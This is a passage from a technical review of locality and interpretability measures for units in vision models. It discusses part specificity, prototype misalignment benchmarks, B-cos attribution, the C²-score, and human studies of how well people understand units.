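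Aniraj and colleagues call this leakage *metonymy*, after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. The first section described how they measured it in DINOv3, by predicting each part's attributes from the averaged features of the right part and of the wrong ones. They used 248 attributes for birds and 32 for faces, and a program divided each image into parts. Their score for each labelled part is

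part specificity = average prediction score from the right part − average prediction score from the other parts

They averaged this over the labelled parts. The table gives the results for DINOv3 and eight other pretrained models, first with exchange between parts allowed and then with it blocked. The blocked run shows how much of a low score comes from attributes that actually occur together.

| Model | Birds, exchange allowed | Birds, blocked | Faces, exchange allowed | Faces, blocked |
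|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| Dense SSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

(SelfPatch and SAM lack the summary token that the blocked version needs.)

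Blocking raises specificity in all seven models that allow the comparison, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7 on birds and 4 to 15 on faces. The face results are more convincing because the attributes of different facial parts are less related to one another. MAE's small gap on birds could mean that it leaks less, but its blocked score is also the lowest, so its features may just be less useful for predicting these attributes.

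On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues measured how often the part that best predicts a sign of disease overlaps the radiologists' outline of that sign. For RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays, blocking raised this from 53% to 62%. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the figure rose from 40% to 90%, but every model's figure for that condition is a multiple of 10%, which suggests there were only about ten images.

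### When a unit peaks in the wrong place

Part specificity measures what a classifier can extract from a part's features, but a single unit may use little of that information. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) therefore examines individual units. Han, Kim and Kwak trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a CLIP vision transformer. For the first 100 units of each layer, they compared the patches where a unit was most active with the patches to which a backward method attributes that activation.

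Before layer 9, mismatches were rare, and all of them were in units that respond to the class token. The class token is an extra vector that summarises the image but has no location in it, so a "strongest patch" can't explain such a unit, as *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) notes. At layer 22, about 14% of the units had a mismatch, but with only 100 units, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. Han and colleagues judged the mismatches by eye.

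One unit, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. The backward map instead marked spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the unit was active only when the picture also contained a frowning face. A locality score based on the unit's activations would assign the unit to the background.

To check the backward maps, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and inserted patches of the photograph one at a time, in order of importance. The unit's activation recovered much faster when the order came from the backward maps than when it came from the unit's activation map. Even units without a mismatch showed a modest gain. For units in a late transformer layer, it therefore makes sense to compute the part shares from both kinds of map, and to distrust the score if the shares disagree.

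### Changing the pixels outside the region

Part-prototype networks have the same problem even when they are convolutional, because neurons in late layers respond to large areas of the image. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) designed a test for it in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test photograph, they take the most active prototype and draw the smallest box that contains the top 10% of its map. They then use 40 gradient-guided steps to search for small changes to the pixels outside the box that lower the prototype's activation as much as possible. If the prototype depended only on what is in the box, these changes would not affect its activation.

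Three scores compare the original photograph with the altered one, and lower is better for all of them:

- **Location change (PLC)** is 1 minus the IoU of the old and new boxes. If a box of 60 by 60 pixels moves 20 pixels sideways, the IoU is 2,400/4,800, so PLC is 50%.
- **Activation change (PAC)** is the relative drop in the prototype's activation. A fall from 4 to 3 is 25%.
- **Rank change (PRC)** counts how many more prototypes of other species now have a higher activation than this one.

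The table gives averages on CUB, along with the drop in classification accuracy. The first five rows are from Sacha and colleagues, who used a ResNet-34 backbone. The last four come from Janusz and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison has newer models. (Their row for ProtoTree mostly repeats ProtoPNet's numbers, so the original values are the ones to use.)

| Model | PLC (%) | PAC (%) | PRC | Accuracy drop (points) |
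|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| ProtoPNet, trained with masking | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| ProtoViT | 21.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 16.5 |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt | 11.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 20.3 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

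Changes outside the highlighted box reduce the activation of ProtoPNet's strongest prototype by almost a quarter. The second row shows how much training can reduce this drop. Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles of the training photographs and penalised the network whenever hiding everything outside a prototype's region changed that prototype's map. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76%.

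InfoDisent's results show that one score is not enough. When the pixels are altered, its top prototype hardly moves or weakens, but other prototypes activate more strongly. On average, about 14 more prototypes of other species overtake the top one, and accuracy falls by 16.5 points.

PAC also depends on how a model defines activation. At each patch, ProtoQuant applies a sharp softmax across its prototypes, which turns their similarities into shares that sum to 1. If one prototype scores 10 and the only other scores 0, the first has a share of 0.99995. If its score falls by a fifth, to 8, its share falls by only 0.03%, to 0.99966. So ProtoQuant's PAC of 0.07% may partly reflect the softmax rather than independence from the surroundings. Similarly, Sacha and colleagues found that TesNet stayed robust when they removed its special training terms, and concluded that its similarity function was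 probably responsible.

The box can also be too large. If a map has one spot on the crown and another on the tail, the box around both may contain the whole bird, and the search can then alter only the background. A diffuse unit can therefore do well on this test for the wrong reason, so reporting the size of the box is useful.

A high PAC shows that pixels outside the box can change the unit's value. Because the search looks for the worst case, natural differences between photographs may change that value much less.

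### What the 2017 masking test measured

Qi and colleagues also changed the photographs, but they measured the effect on the classifier's prediction rather than on the unit. In the masking experiment described earlier, they gave the classifier only the pixels where a map exceeded a set fraction of its peak. With that fraction set to 5%, accuracy was 84.3% using the regions from the five units' maps, 67.4% using those from the single map of the class output, and 88.0% on the original photographs.

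| Threshold (share of the peak) | Five units' maps | Class-output map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| 5% | 84.3% | 67.4% |
| 10% | 77.7% | 54.8% |
| 30% | 41.0% | 18.3% |

Five maps may reveal more of the photograph than one. If each map showed a random 15% of the pixels, the five together would show 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. The real maps overlap, so their combined area would be smaller, but it could still be two or three times the area of a single map. Qi and colleagues do not report the area.

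Lowering the class-output map's threshold from 5% to 1% reveals more pixels, but its accuracy reaches only 79.2%, below the 84.3% of the five maps at 5%. This comparison is not conclusive, because the single map at 1% may still show less of the bird than the five maps do at 5%. The contrastive method sets many pixels to exactly zero, and no positive threshold can reveal those.

A fair comparison would need a separate threshold for each photograph, set so that both methods reveal, say, 20% of the pixels. Five blobs placed at random on the bird would be a useful control. If they did as well as the five maps while covering the same area, the advantage would come from sampling several places and not from the units.

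Even with equal areas, we would learn little about any one unit from the test. The classifier receives only the combined region, so we could shuffle the five maps among the five units and get exactly the same accuracy. The test shows that the maps together cover enough evidence for the prediction. To check a single map, you would mask the photograph with that map alone and record how that unit's activation changes.

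### Maps that add up exactly

One reply to all of this is to build a network whose maps are correct by construction. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do so in FaCT with *B-cos layers*. Such a layer has no bias term, scales its weights to length 1, and multiplies the usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input. With the simplest power,

output = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|

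For weights (0.6, 0.8) and inputs (24, 7), the weighted sum is 14.4 + 5.6 = 20 and the cosine is 0.8, so the output is 0.8 × 20 = 16. The inputs contribute 0.8 × 14.4 = 11.52 and 0.8 × 5.6 = 4.48, which add up to the output.

For any one photograph, each layer therefore acts like an ordinary matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives a single one that leads from the pixels to the unit. FaCT's sparse autoencoder has no bias in its encoder either. A bias would add something to the activation that belongs to no pixel. Without one,

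unit's activation, summed over all positions = sum of the pixels' contributions

A consistent sum is not enough to show that a map reflects the unit, since maps from excitation backpropagation add up to 1 for every unit. In FaCT, the contributions add up to the unit's activation and come from the same multiplications that produced that activation.

However, an input's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. In the example, the second input contributes 4.48, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 7.36, to 8.64, because the weighted sum falls to 14.4 and the cosine falls to 0.6. Even an input that contributes nothing can affect the output. With weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4), the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all from the first input, but removing the second raises the output to 3. So a FaCT map can lie entirely on the beak even when a change to the wing alters the unit's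 value.

Part shares computed from these maps also depend on how negative contributions are handled. If the beak contributes +6, the wing +2 and the background −3, the activation is 5. Most of the scores require dropping the negative value, which gives the beak 75% and the wing 25%, but these are shares of 8, which no longer matches the activation.

FaCT's guarantee is still much stronger than what most maps offer, but it applies only to networks with this design. It can't be used to check a unit in an ordinary, already trained classifier.

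### Models confined to one part

The other reply is to restrict what a unit can receive. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) does this late in the network. Its model predicts CUB's 312 attributes and then the species. It has 12 part tokens, each a weighted average of DINOv3 patch vectors, and a fixed list assigns 293 of the attributes to one part token each. The remaining 19, which describe overall size and shape, use a separate token for the whole bird. A unit for beak colour receives only the beak token, and training cannot connect it to the wing token.

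Nothing in this design forces the beak token to draw on the beak. Ramachandram measured how often a token's strongest patch lay within one patch of the right keypoint. This happened 8.0% of the time when no keypoints guided training, 52.8% with keypoints for only about 27 photographs, and 70.4% with keypoints for every photograph. Classification accuracy was 86.4% without the guidance and 88.9% with it, so accuracy barely showed whether the tokens were in the right places.

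A correctly placed beak token can still contain information about the wing. The token is an average of DINOv3 vectors, and DINOv3's part specificity on birds is one of the lowest in the table above.

Aniraj and colleagues restrict the information earlier. In their two-stage model, the first stage finds the parts and the second processes each part separately, so that its patches never exchange information with those of other parts. The best version raised part specificity from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces, compared with a model that has only the first stage. On X-rays, overlap with the radiologists' outlines rose from 58% to 76%. Some of this gain may come from larger masks, since this version produces the largest ones and a single shared pixel counts as overlap.

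The two-stage model is slower than the one-stage model, processing 143 images a second instead of 310. Its second stage alone predicts bird attributes about as well as the one-stage model (34.2 against 34.7 mean average precision), but does much worse on faces (63.5 against 72.0). This suggests that the one-stage model was using other parts of the face to predict many of the attributes.

Adding the two stages' predictions together gives the best accuracy on all three datasets, but the combined prediction loses the guarantee because information moves freely between parts in the first stage. In practice, users therefore have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, though Aniraj and colleagues conclude otherwise. Only the second stage's predictions have the guarantee, and even there a mask's shape could carry a little information about other parts, because the first stage uses the whole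 bird to draw the masks.

### Removing or replacing the part

For an ordinary network, the most direct check is to edit the part that the unit seems to cover. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* compares three ways to change the irrelevant pixels. An adversarial search finds the largest effect but can produce images unlike any real photograph. Switching to another real photograph with the same concept avoids this but changes the concept's own region, so it can't isolate the effect of the surroundings. Masking falls between the two and needs only the labelled regions. The paper masks a concept's own region, then the regions of other concepts that don't overlap it, and compares the effects.

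The same idea works for a single unit:

1. On half of the photographs, find the part with the largest average share of the unit's map. Use the other half for the remaining steps.
2. Record the unit's activation in each whole photograph, for example its highest value over all patches.
3. Remove the part and record the activation again. Use the labelled mask and not the unit's own map, because a diffuse map would remove half the bird.
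4. Put the part back and remove an equal area elsewhere on the same animal.
5. Keep only the part and remove everything else.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a different filling.

The last step matters because the filling can affect the result. A grey patch has edges that may excite or suppress the unit, and an inpainting program may well draw a new beak where the old one was. If grey and blurred fillings lead to the same conclusion, the result is probably due to the missing part rather than the filling.

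The table shows how three units might respond. All three have maps that lie entirely on the beak.

| What the unit depends on | Whole photograph | Beak removed | Equal area of wing removed | Only beak kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Whole bird | 10 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Wing | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the beak shows that the third unit is not a beak unit, but it doesn't rule out the second, which loses most of its activation just as a true beak unit would. Keeping only the beak distinguishes the second unit from a true beak unit. This second test is especially important for units that researchers read patch by patch, because erasing the patch where a unit is active usually lowers its value, regardless of where the rest of its evidence came from.

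Replacing a part with the same part from another image avoids blank areas. Suppose the unit's activation is 10 on bird A and 2 on bird B. After their beaks are exchanged, it is 9 on B's body with A's beak and 3 on A's body with B's beak. Changing the beak makes a difference of 10 − 3 = 7 on A's body and 9 − 2 = 7 on B's, an average of 7. Changing the body makes a difference of 1 with either beak. The two averages always add up to the original gap, here 8, so the beak accounts for 7/8 of it. In photographs, the pasted beak has to match in size, angle and lighting. FunnyBirds is easier to use because its program can redraw the same bird with only the beak changed.

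A unit that passes all of these tests may still respond to the beak's colour, shape or texture, and masks can't separate these because they occupy the same pixels. For such cases, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes the unit instead of the photograph. It raises or lowers one sparse-autoencoder unit and reconstructs an image from the altered features to show whether the colour or the texture changes.

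## When the labels do not fit what the unit detects

A unit can have an accurate map and still get a bad locality score because the dataset has no label for what the unit detects. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared their model's units with PartImageNet's part masks, they found one that detects ships' masts, although the dataset's only labels for boats are "body" and "sail". Another detects the blaze on a dog's face, a white stripe that fills only a small part of the region labeled "head". They also show units for grass, helmets, floral dresses and the windows of a minivan, none of which has its own label.

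Such units don't all get bad scores. The table gives the entropy and best IoU for four kinds of unit found in the FaCT models, calculated from invented areas. The blaze covers 5% of the head. The fur covers a whole animal, and the body makes up 69% of the animal's area, as in an earlier example. The shoreline is a strip that covers 5% of the sea and 5% of an equally large beach.

| What the unit marks | Where the map falls | Entropy | Best IoU |
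|---|---|---|---|
| Blaze | Inside "head" | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mast | Unlabelled pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | Head, body, feet and tail | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Shoreline | Half on sea, half on sand | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Entropy penalises the fur and shoreline units, while IoU penalises every unit except the fur unit. A missing label can also make a score too good. The mast has no label, so the mast unit's whole map counts as background and gets a good entropy score.

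CUB's labels have the same problem with colours. The most important units in the goldfinch and towhee examples mark golden and green feathers, which can lie on several labelled parts. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained without human concepts so that their method would also work in fields where people have no expert knowledge. But nobody could label the parts in such a field, so there would be no locality score to check the result.

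This objection is easy to overuse because any bad score can be blamed on missing labels. Pardyl and colleagues looked at the photographs where DisParQ's segmentation fell furthest behind the best competing method. All were close-ups in which a single labelled part, almost always the head, filled the frame. DisParQ divided the head into pieces such as the snout, eyes and ears, and only one piece could match the label. They attribute the gap to the labels, which is plausible because the pieces have familiar names. However, a unit that marked an arbitrary patch of the head would fail in the same way, so we can't use the part labels to distinguish the two cases.

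### The C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose a score that needs no part labels. The *C²-score* measures whether DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, has similar features at the places a unit marks in different photographs. It takes five steps:

1. Run each photograph through DINOv2 and enlarge the features so that every pixel has a feature vector. Subtract the dataset's average vector, because otherwise even unrelated pixels look similar.
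2. Average the vectors under the unit's map, weighting each pixel by its share of the map. This gives one vector per photograph.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of every two photographs. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Add up the similarities, giving more weight to photographs that activate the unit strongly.
5. Average over all units and subtract the value for a random unit, which has a random map in every photograph.

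If *e*(*I*) is the averaged vector for photograph *I*, and *s*(*I*) is that photograph's share of the unit's total activation, then

consistency = sum over all pairs of different photographs of *s*(*I*) × *s*(*J*) × cos(*e*(*I*), *e*(*J*))

C²-score = average consistency of the units − consistency of a random unit

Suppose three photographs have activation shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The similarity is 0.9 between photographs 1 and 2, 0.6 between 1 and 3, and 0.5 between 2 and 3. Each pair counts in both orders, so the consistency is 2 × (0.135 + 0.060 + 0.030) = 0.45.

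Even if all three similarities were 1, the consistency would be only 0.62, because the formula leaves out each photograph's pairing with itself. As written, the formula therefore has a lower maximum for units with few photographs. The maximum is 0.90 with ten equally strong photographs and 0.99 with 100. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the strongest 5% of the photographs that activate a unit, and at least ten where there are that many, so this matters mainly for units that few photographs activate.

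The random unit's consistency is 0.0005 over all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class, because photographs of one class resemble each other. Some methods learn separate units for each class, and their units would look consistent whatever they marked if the random unit's consistency were not subtracted.

A helmet unit gets a high C²-score even though it has no part label and is active on several classes, so the score can identify at least some units that part labels miss. On ResNet-50, FaCT's units score 0.37 and the channels of the same type of network score 0.09. Wittenmayer and colleagues also report scores of 0.465 for CFM and 0.295 for PatchSAE.

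Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked the score against human judgement, using ratings that 38 volunteers had given units for interpretability on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared each volunteer's ranking of the late-layer units with the ranking by C². The rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. The volunteers worked in ten groups, so the 38 correlations are not independent, but all ten groups would be positive by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

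This is good evidence that the C²-score tracks something people care about. But the volunteers rated interpretability, not consistency, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a study designed for the C²-score could be more informative. They call the score superior to annotations, but their evidence is a set of example images. They didn't correlate a part-label score with the same ratings, so we don't know which score would match people's ratings better.

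### What the C²-score measures

The C²-score measures consistency, not locality. The table shows three units from the section on entropy, under the assumption that DINOv2's vectors always point in one direction for beaks and another for tails, with a cosine of 0.2 between the two directions.

| Unit's map in two photographs | Per-image entropy | Pooled entropy | Similarity of the averaged vectors |
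|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, then beak | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beak, then tail | 0 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Half beak and half tail, both times | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |

A unit that always covers the same two parts gets as good a similarity as one that covers only the beak. But the similarity separates the switching unit from the one that covers both parts, which pooled entropy can't do. The C²-score therefore works well alongside per-image entropy. Without part labels, one could pair the C²-score with a measure of the map's size. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues count the pixels needed to cover 80% of a map's positive mass, which separates a unit for animal eyes, whose map is small, from one for fur, whose map is large.

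The random baseline can also be too low for a unit that is active on only one class. Suppose a unit in a shared dictionary is active only on zebras, but its map falls in a random place in each photograph. Its consistency would be about 0.40, the value for random maps within one class. The baseline subtracted from this would be only 0.0005, because the dictionary covers all classes. The unit would then score slightly above FaCT's average of 0.37, even though its maps are meaningless. Subtracting the value for random maps on each unit's own photographs would fix this.

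Class membership probably doesn't explain most of the published scores, though. Some units score well across several classes, and CFM's C²-score falls as its dictionary grows, even though larger dictionaries usually have more specialised units.

A harder problem is that the score depends on what DINOv2 learned to represent as similar. A unit that detects yellow might correctly mark both school buses and flowers, but DINOv2's vectors for a bus and a petal probably differ a lot, because they also represent the kind of object. The unit could then get a poor C²-score, much as it got a poor part score, because neither measure has a category for yellow. A unit could also get a better score than it should, because DINOv2's features at one part of an animal carry information about the other parts, so maps on different parts of similar animals may have similar vectors.

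Comparisons between methods can also be uneven. CFM smooths its features using DINO, an earlier model from the same family as DINOv2. This may explain some of CFM's lead over PatchSAE, and a method built on DINOv2 itself, such as DisParQ, could gain even more.

### Whether people understand local units better

People can judge units that no dataset has labels for. In May 2026, Colin and colleagues published a study of six vision transformers, with about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and chose the units that contributed most to the model's predictions on 559 ImageNet photographs, which gave 545 to 1,305 different units per model.

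For each unit, participants saw one synthetic image and nine photographs that activate it strongly, with a heat map for each photograph. They then did one of two tasks. In the click task, they saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the unit to respond. In the description task, they wrote what they thought the unit represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The click score depends on the heat map's value at the clicked pixel. A click on the peak gets 100, and a click on a pixel with the map's average value gets 50. The descriptions get two scores. *Plausibility* is their similarity to image crops around the unit's peaks, computed with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. *Agreement* is how similar different participants' descriptions of the same unit are.

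| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Colin and colleagues measured locality without part labels, using *Hoyer sparsity*. For a heat map with *n* pixels, it is

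*H* = (√*n* − sum of the values ÷ √(sum of the squared values)) ÷ (√*n* − 1)

With 100 pixels, *H* is 1 if a single pixel is active, 0.56 if 25 are equally active and 0 if all are. Across the six models, average *H* had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Accuracy on ImageNet had no significant correlation with any of them.

These correlations are very high, but they come from only six points. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.91 with six points is about 0.38 to 0.99. The paper reports them as Spearman rank correlations, but a Spearman correlation over six points without ties can't equal 0.91. They are probably ordinary Pearson correlations, which a single unusual model can change a lot.

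A click at a random pixel scores 75 − 50*f* on average, where *f* is the fraction of pixels below the map's average value. This is 50 if half of the pixels are below the average, but only 30 if 90% are, as on a compact map. Guessing therefore does worse on local units, which makes their higher click scores more convincing.

Hoyer sparsity doesn't depend on where the active pixels are, so 25 scattered pixels get the same value as 25 in one blob. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the heat maps compress as image files, since maps compress better when their active pixels are grouped. The correlations went in the expected direction, but only the correlation with agreement (−0.88) was significant. The evidence is stronger for maps with few active pixels than for maps confined to one place.

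The study doesn't show that locality causes understanding, because the six models differ in many other ways. For example, the match between a model's broad categories and human similarity judgements also correlated at about 0.85 with all three scores. Colin and colleagues note that such properties may vary together. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, did better than DINOv2 on the click task, but the two models also differ in other ways. A controlled test would train one model twice and change only the part of the objective that promotes locality.

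Averages over models are also weak evidence about single units. People might understand a model's compact and diffuse units equally well, even if models with more compact units did better overall. Colin and colleagues have a click score and heat maps for hundreds of units per model, so one could check this within each model.

There is also some evidence that a unit's map doesn't have to be local for people to understand the unit. In a user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed people the same units with and without the maps. The maps raised the ratings of early-layer units by about half a point on average, but they raised the rating of a unit for image backgrounds by 3.0 points and that of a unit for upward curves by 2.5. Neither is a part, and a background usually fills much of the photograph, yet people could understand both once they saw where the units were active.

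### Matching and rating units

DINOv2's units received the highest confidence ratings in the table above but the lowest click score and agreement. People can therefore feel that they understand a unit when they don't, so a study that only collects ratings provides weaker evidence than one with a task people can get wrong.

Pardyl and colleagues used both with 120 participants, who judged units from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM on birds, cars and PartImageNet. In the matching task, participants saw the patches that activate a unit most, then chose which of four regions in a new photograph matched the unit. They could also answer "none of the above", so guessing would be right at most 25% of the time.

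| Method | All | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 53% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

(The paper's appendix gives CFM's overall result as 51.5%.)

Participants scored well above chance on all three methods' units, and DisParQ's lead was statistically significant overall. However, the significance tests treat the participants as the sample, not the units, and the study had only 21 units per method. If the success rate varied between units with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 21 units would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two methods would have one of about 6. DisParQ's 9-point lead over PIP-Net could then partly reflect which units the researchers drew, though its lead over CFM is less likely to.

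The task's design may also help DisParQ. All four regions came from the method that participants were judging, and DisParQ's regions never overlap. If two of CFM's regions covered nearly the same area, participants could understand the unit and still pick the wrong region.

DisParQ also got the best consistency ratings overall, but on PartImageNet all three methods got similarly low ratings. DisParQ had its largest lead over PIP-Net in matching, 16 points, on that same dataset, so matching and consistency rating don't measure the same thing.

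Wittenmayer and colleagues collected ratings for many more units, but only from CFM. Their 1,000 questions covered 908 real units and 92 fake ones, made by combining photographs and regions from randomly chosen units. Five people rated each. They judged more than half of the units mostly or completely consistent, and rated rarely active units slightly more consistent than common ones.

The study excluded anyone who rated a fake unit above 3 out of 5, which left 152 participants. This removes careless people, but it also means the low ratings for fake units are partly a result of the filter. The study shows that people find many CFM units consistent, but not that these units are more consistent than PatchSAE's, because nobody rated another method's units in the same way.

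### Whether part-label scores predict understanding

None of these results directly tests the scores that use part labels, and Hoyer sparsity can disagree with entropy over parts. A small blob on the border between a dog's head and body has a high Hoyer sparsity but an entropy of ln 2 (about 0.69). A map that covers a whole snake has a low Hoyer sparsity but an entropy of about 0.2. Colin and colleagues' correlations therefore support compact maps, which may not lie on one labelled part.

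The matching task allows a rough comparison between the scores and participants' success rates. On PartImageNet, overlap locality puts DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM in the same order as the success rates, whereas consistency places CFM above PIP-Net and impurity places CFM above DisParQ. But a meaningless score would put three methods in the right order one time in six. On birds, purity gives the right order but puts DisParQ well ahead of PIP-Net, although participants matched the two methods' units almost equally often.

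A proper test would compare the scores with people's answers unit by unit. The 908 units that people rated for CFM would be a good start, because one can compute the impurity of any that are active in enough PartImageNet photographs. A matching task would be better, and it should include units for colours, textures and shorelines as well as parts. If people matched the colour, texture and shoreline units as reliably as they matched beaks, a poor part score would not be a reason to call a unit hard to understand.
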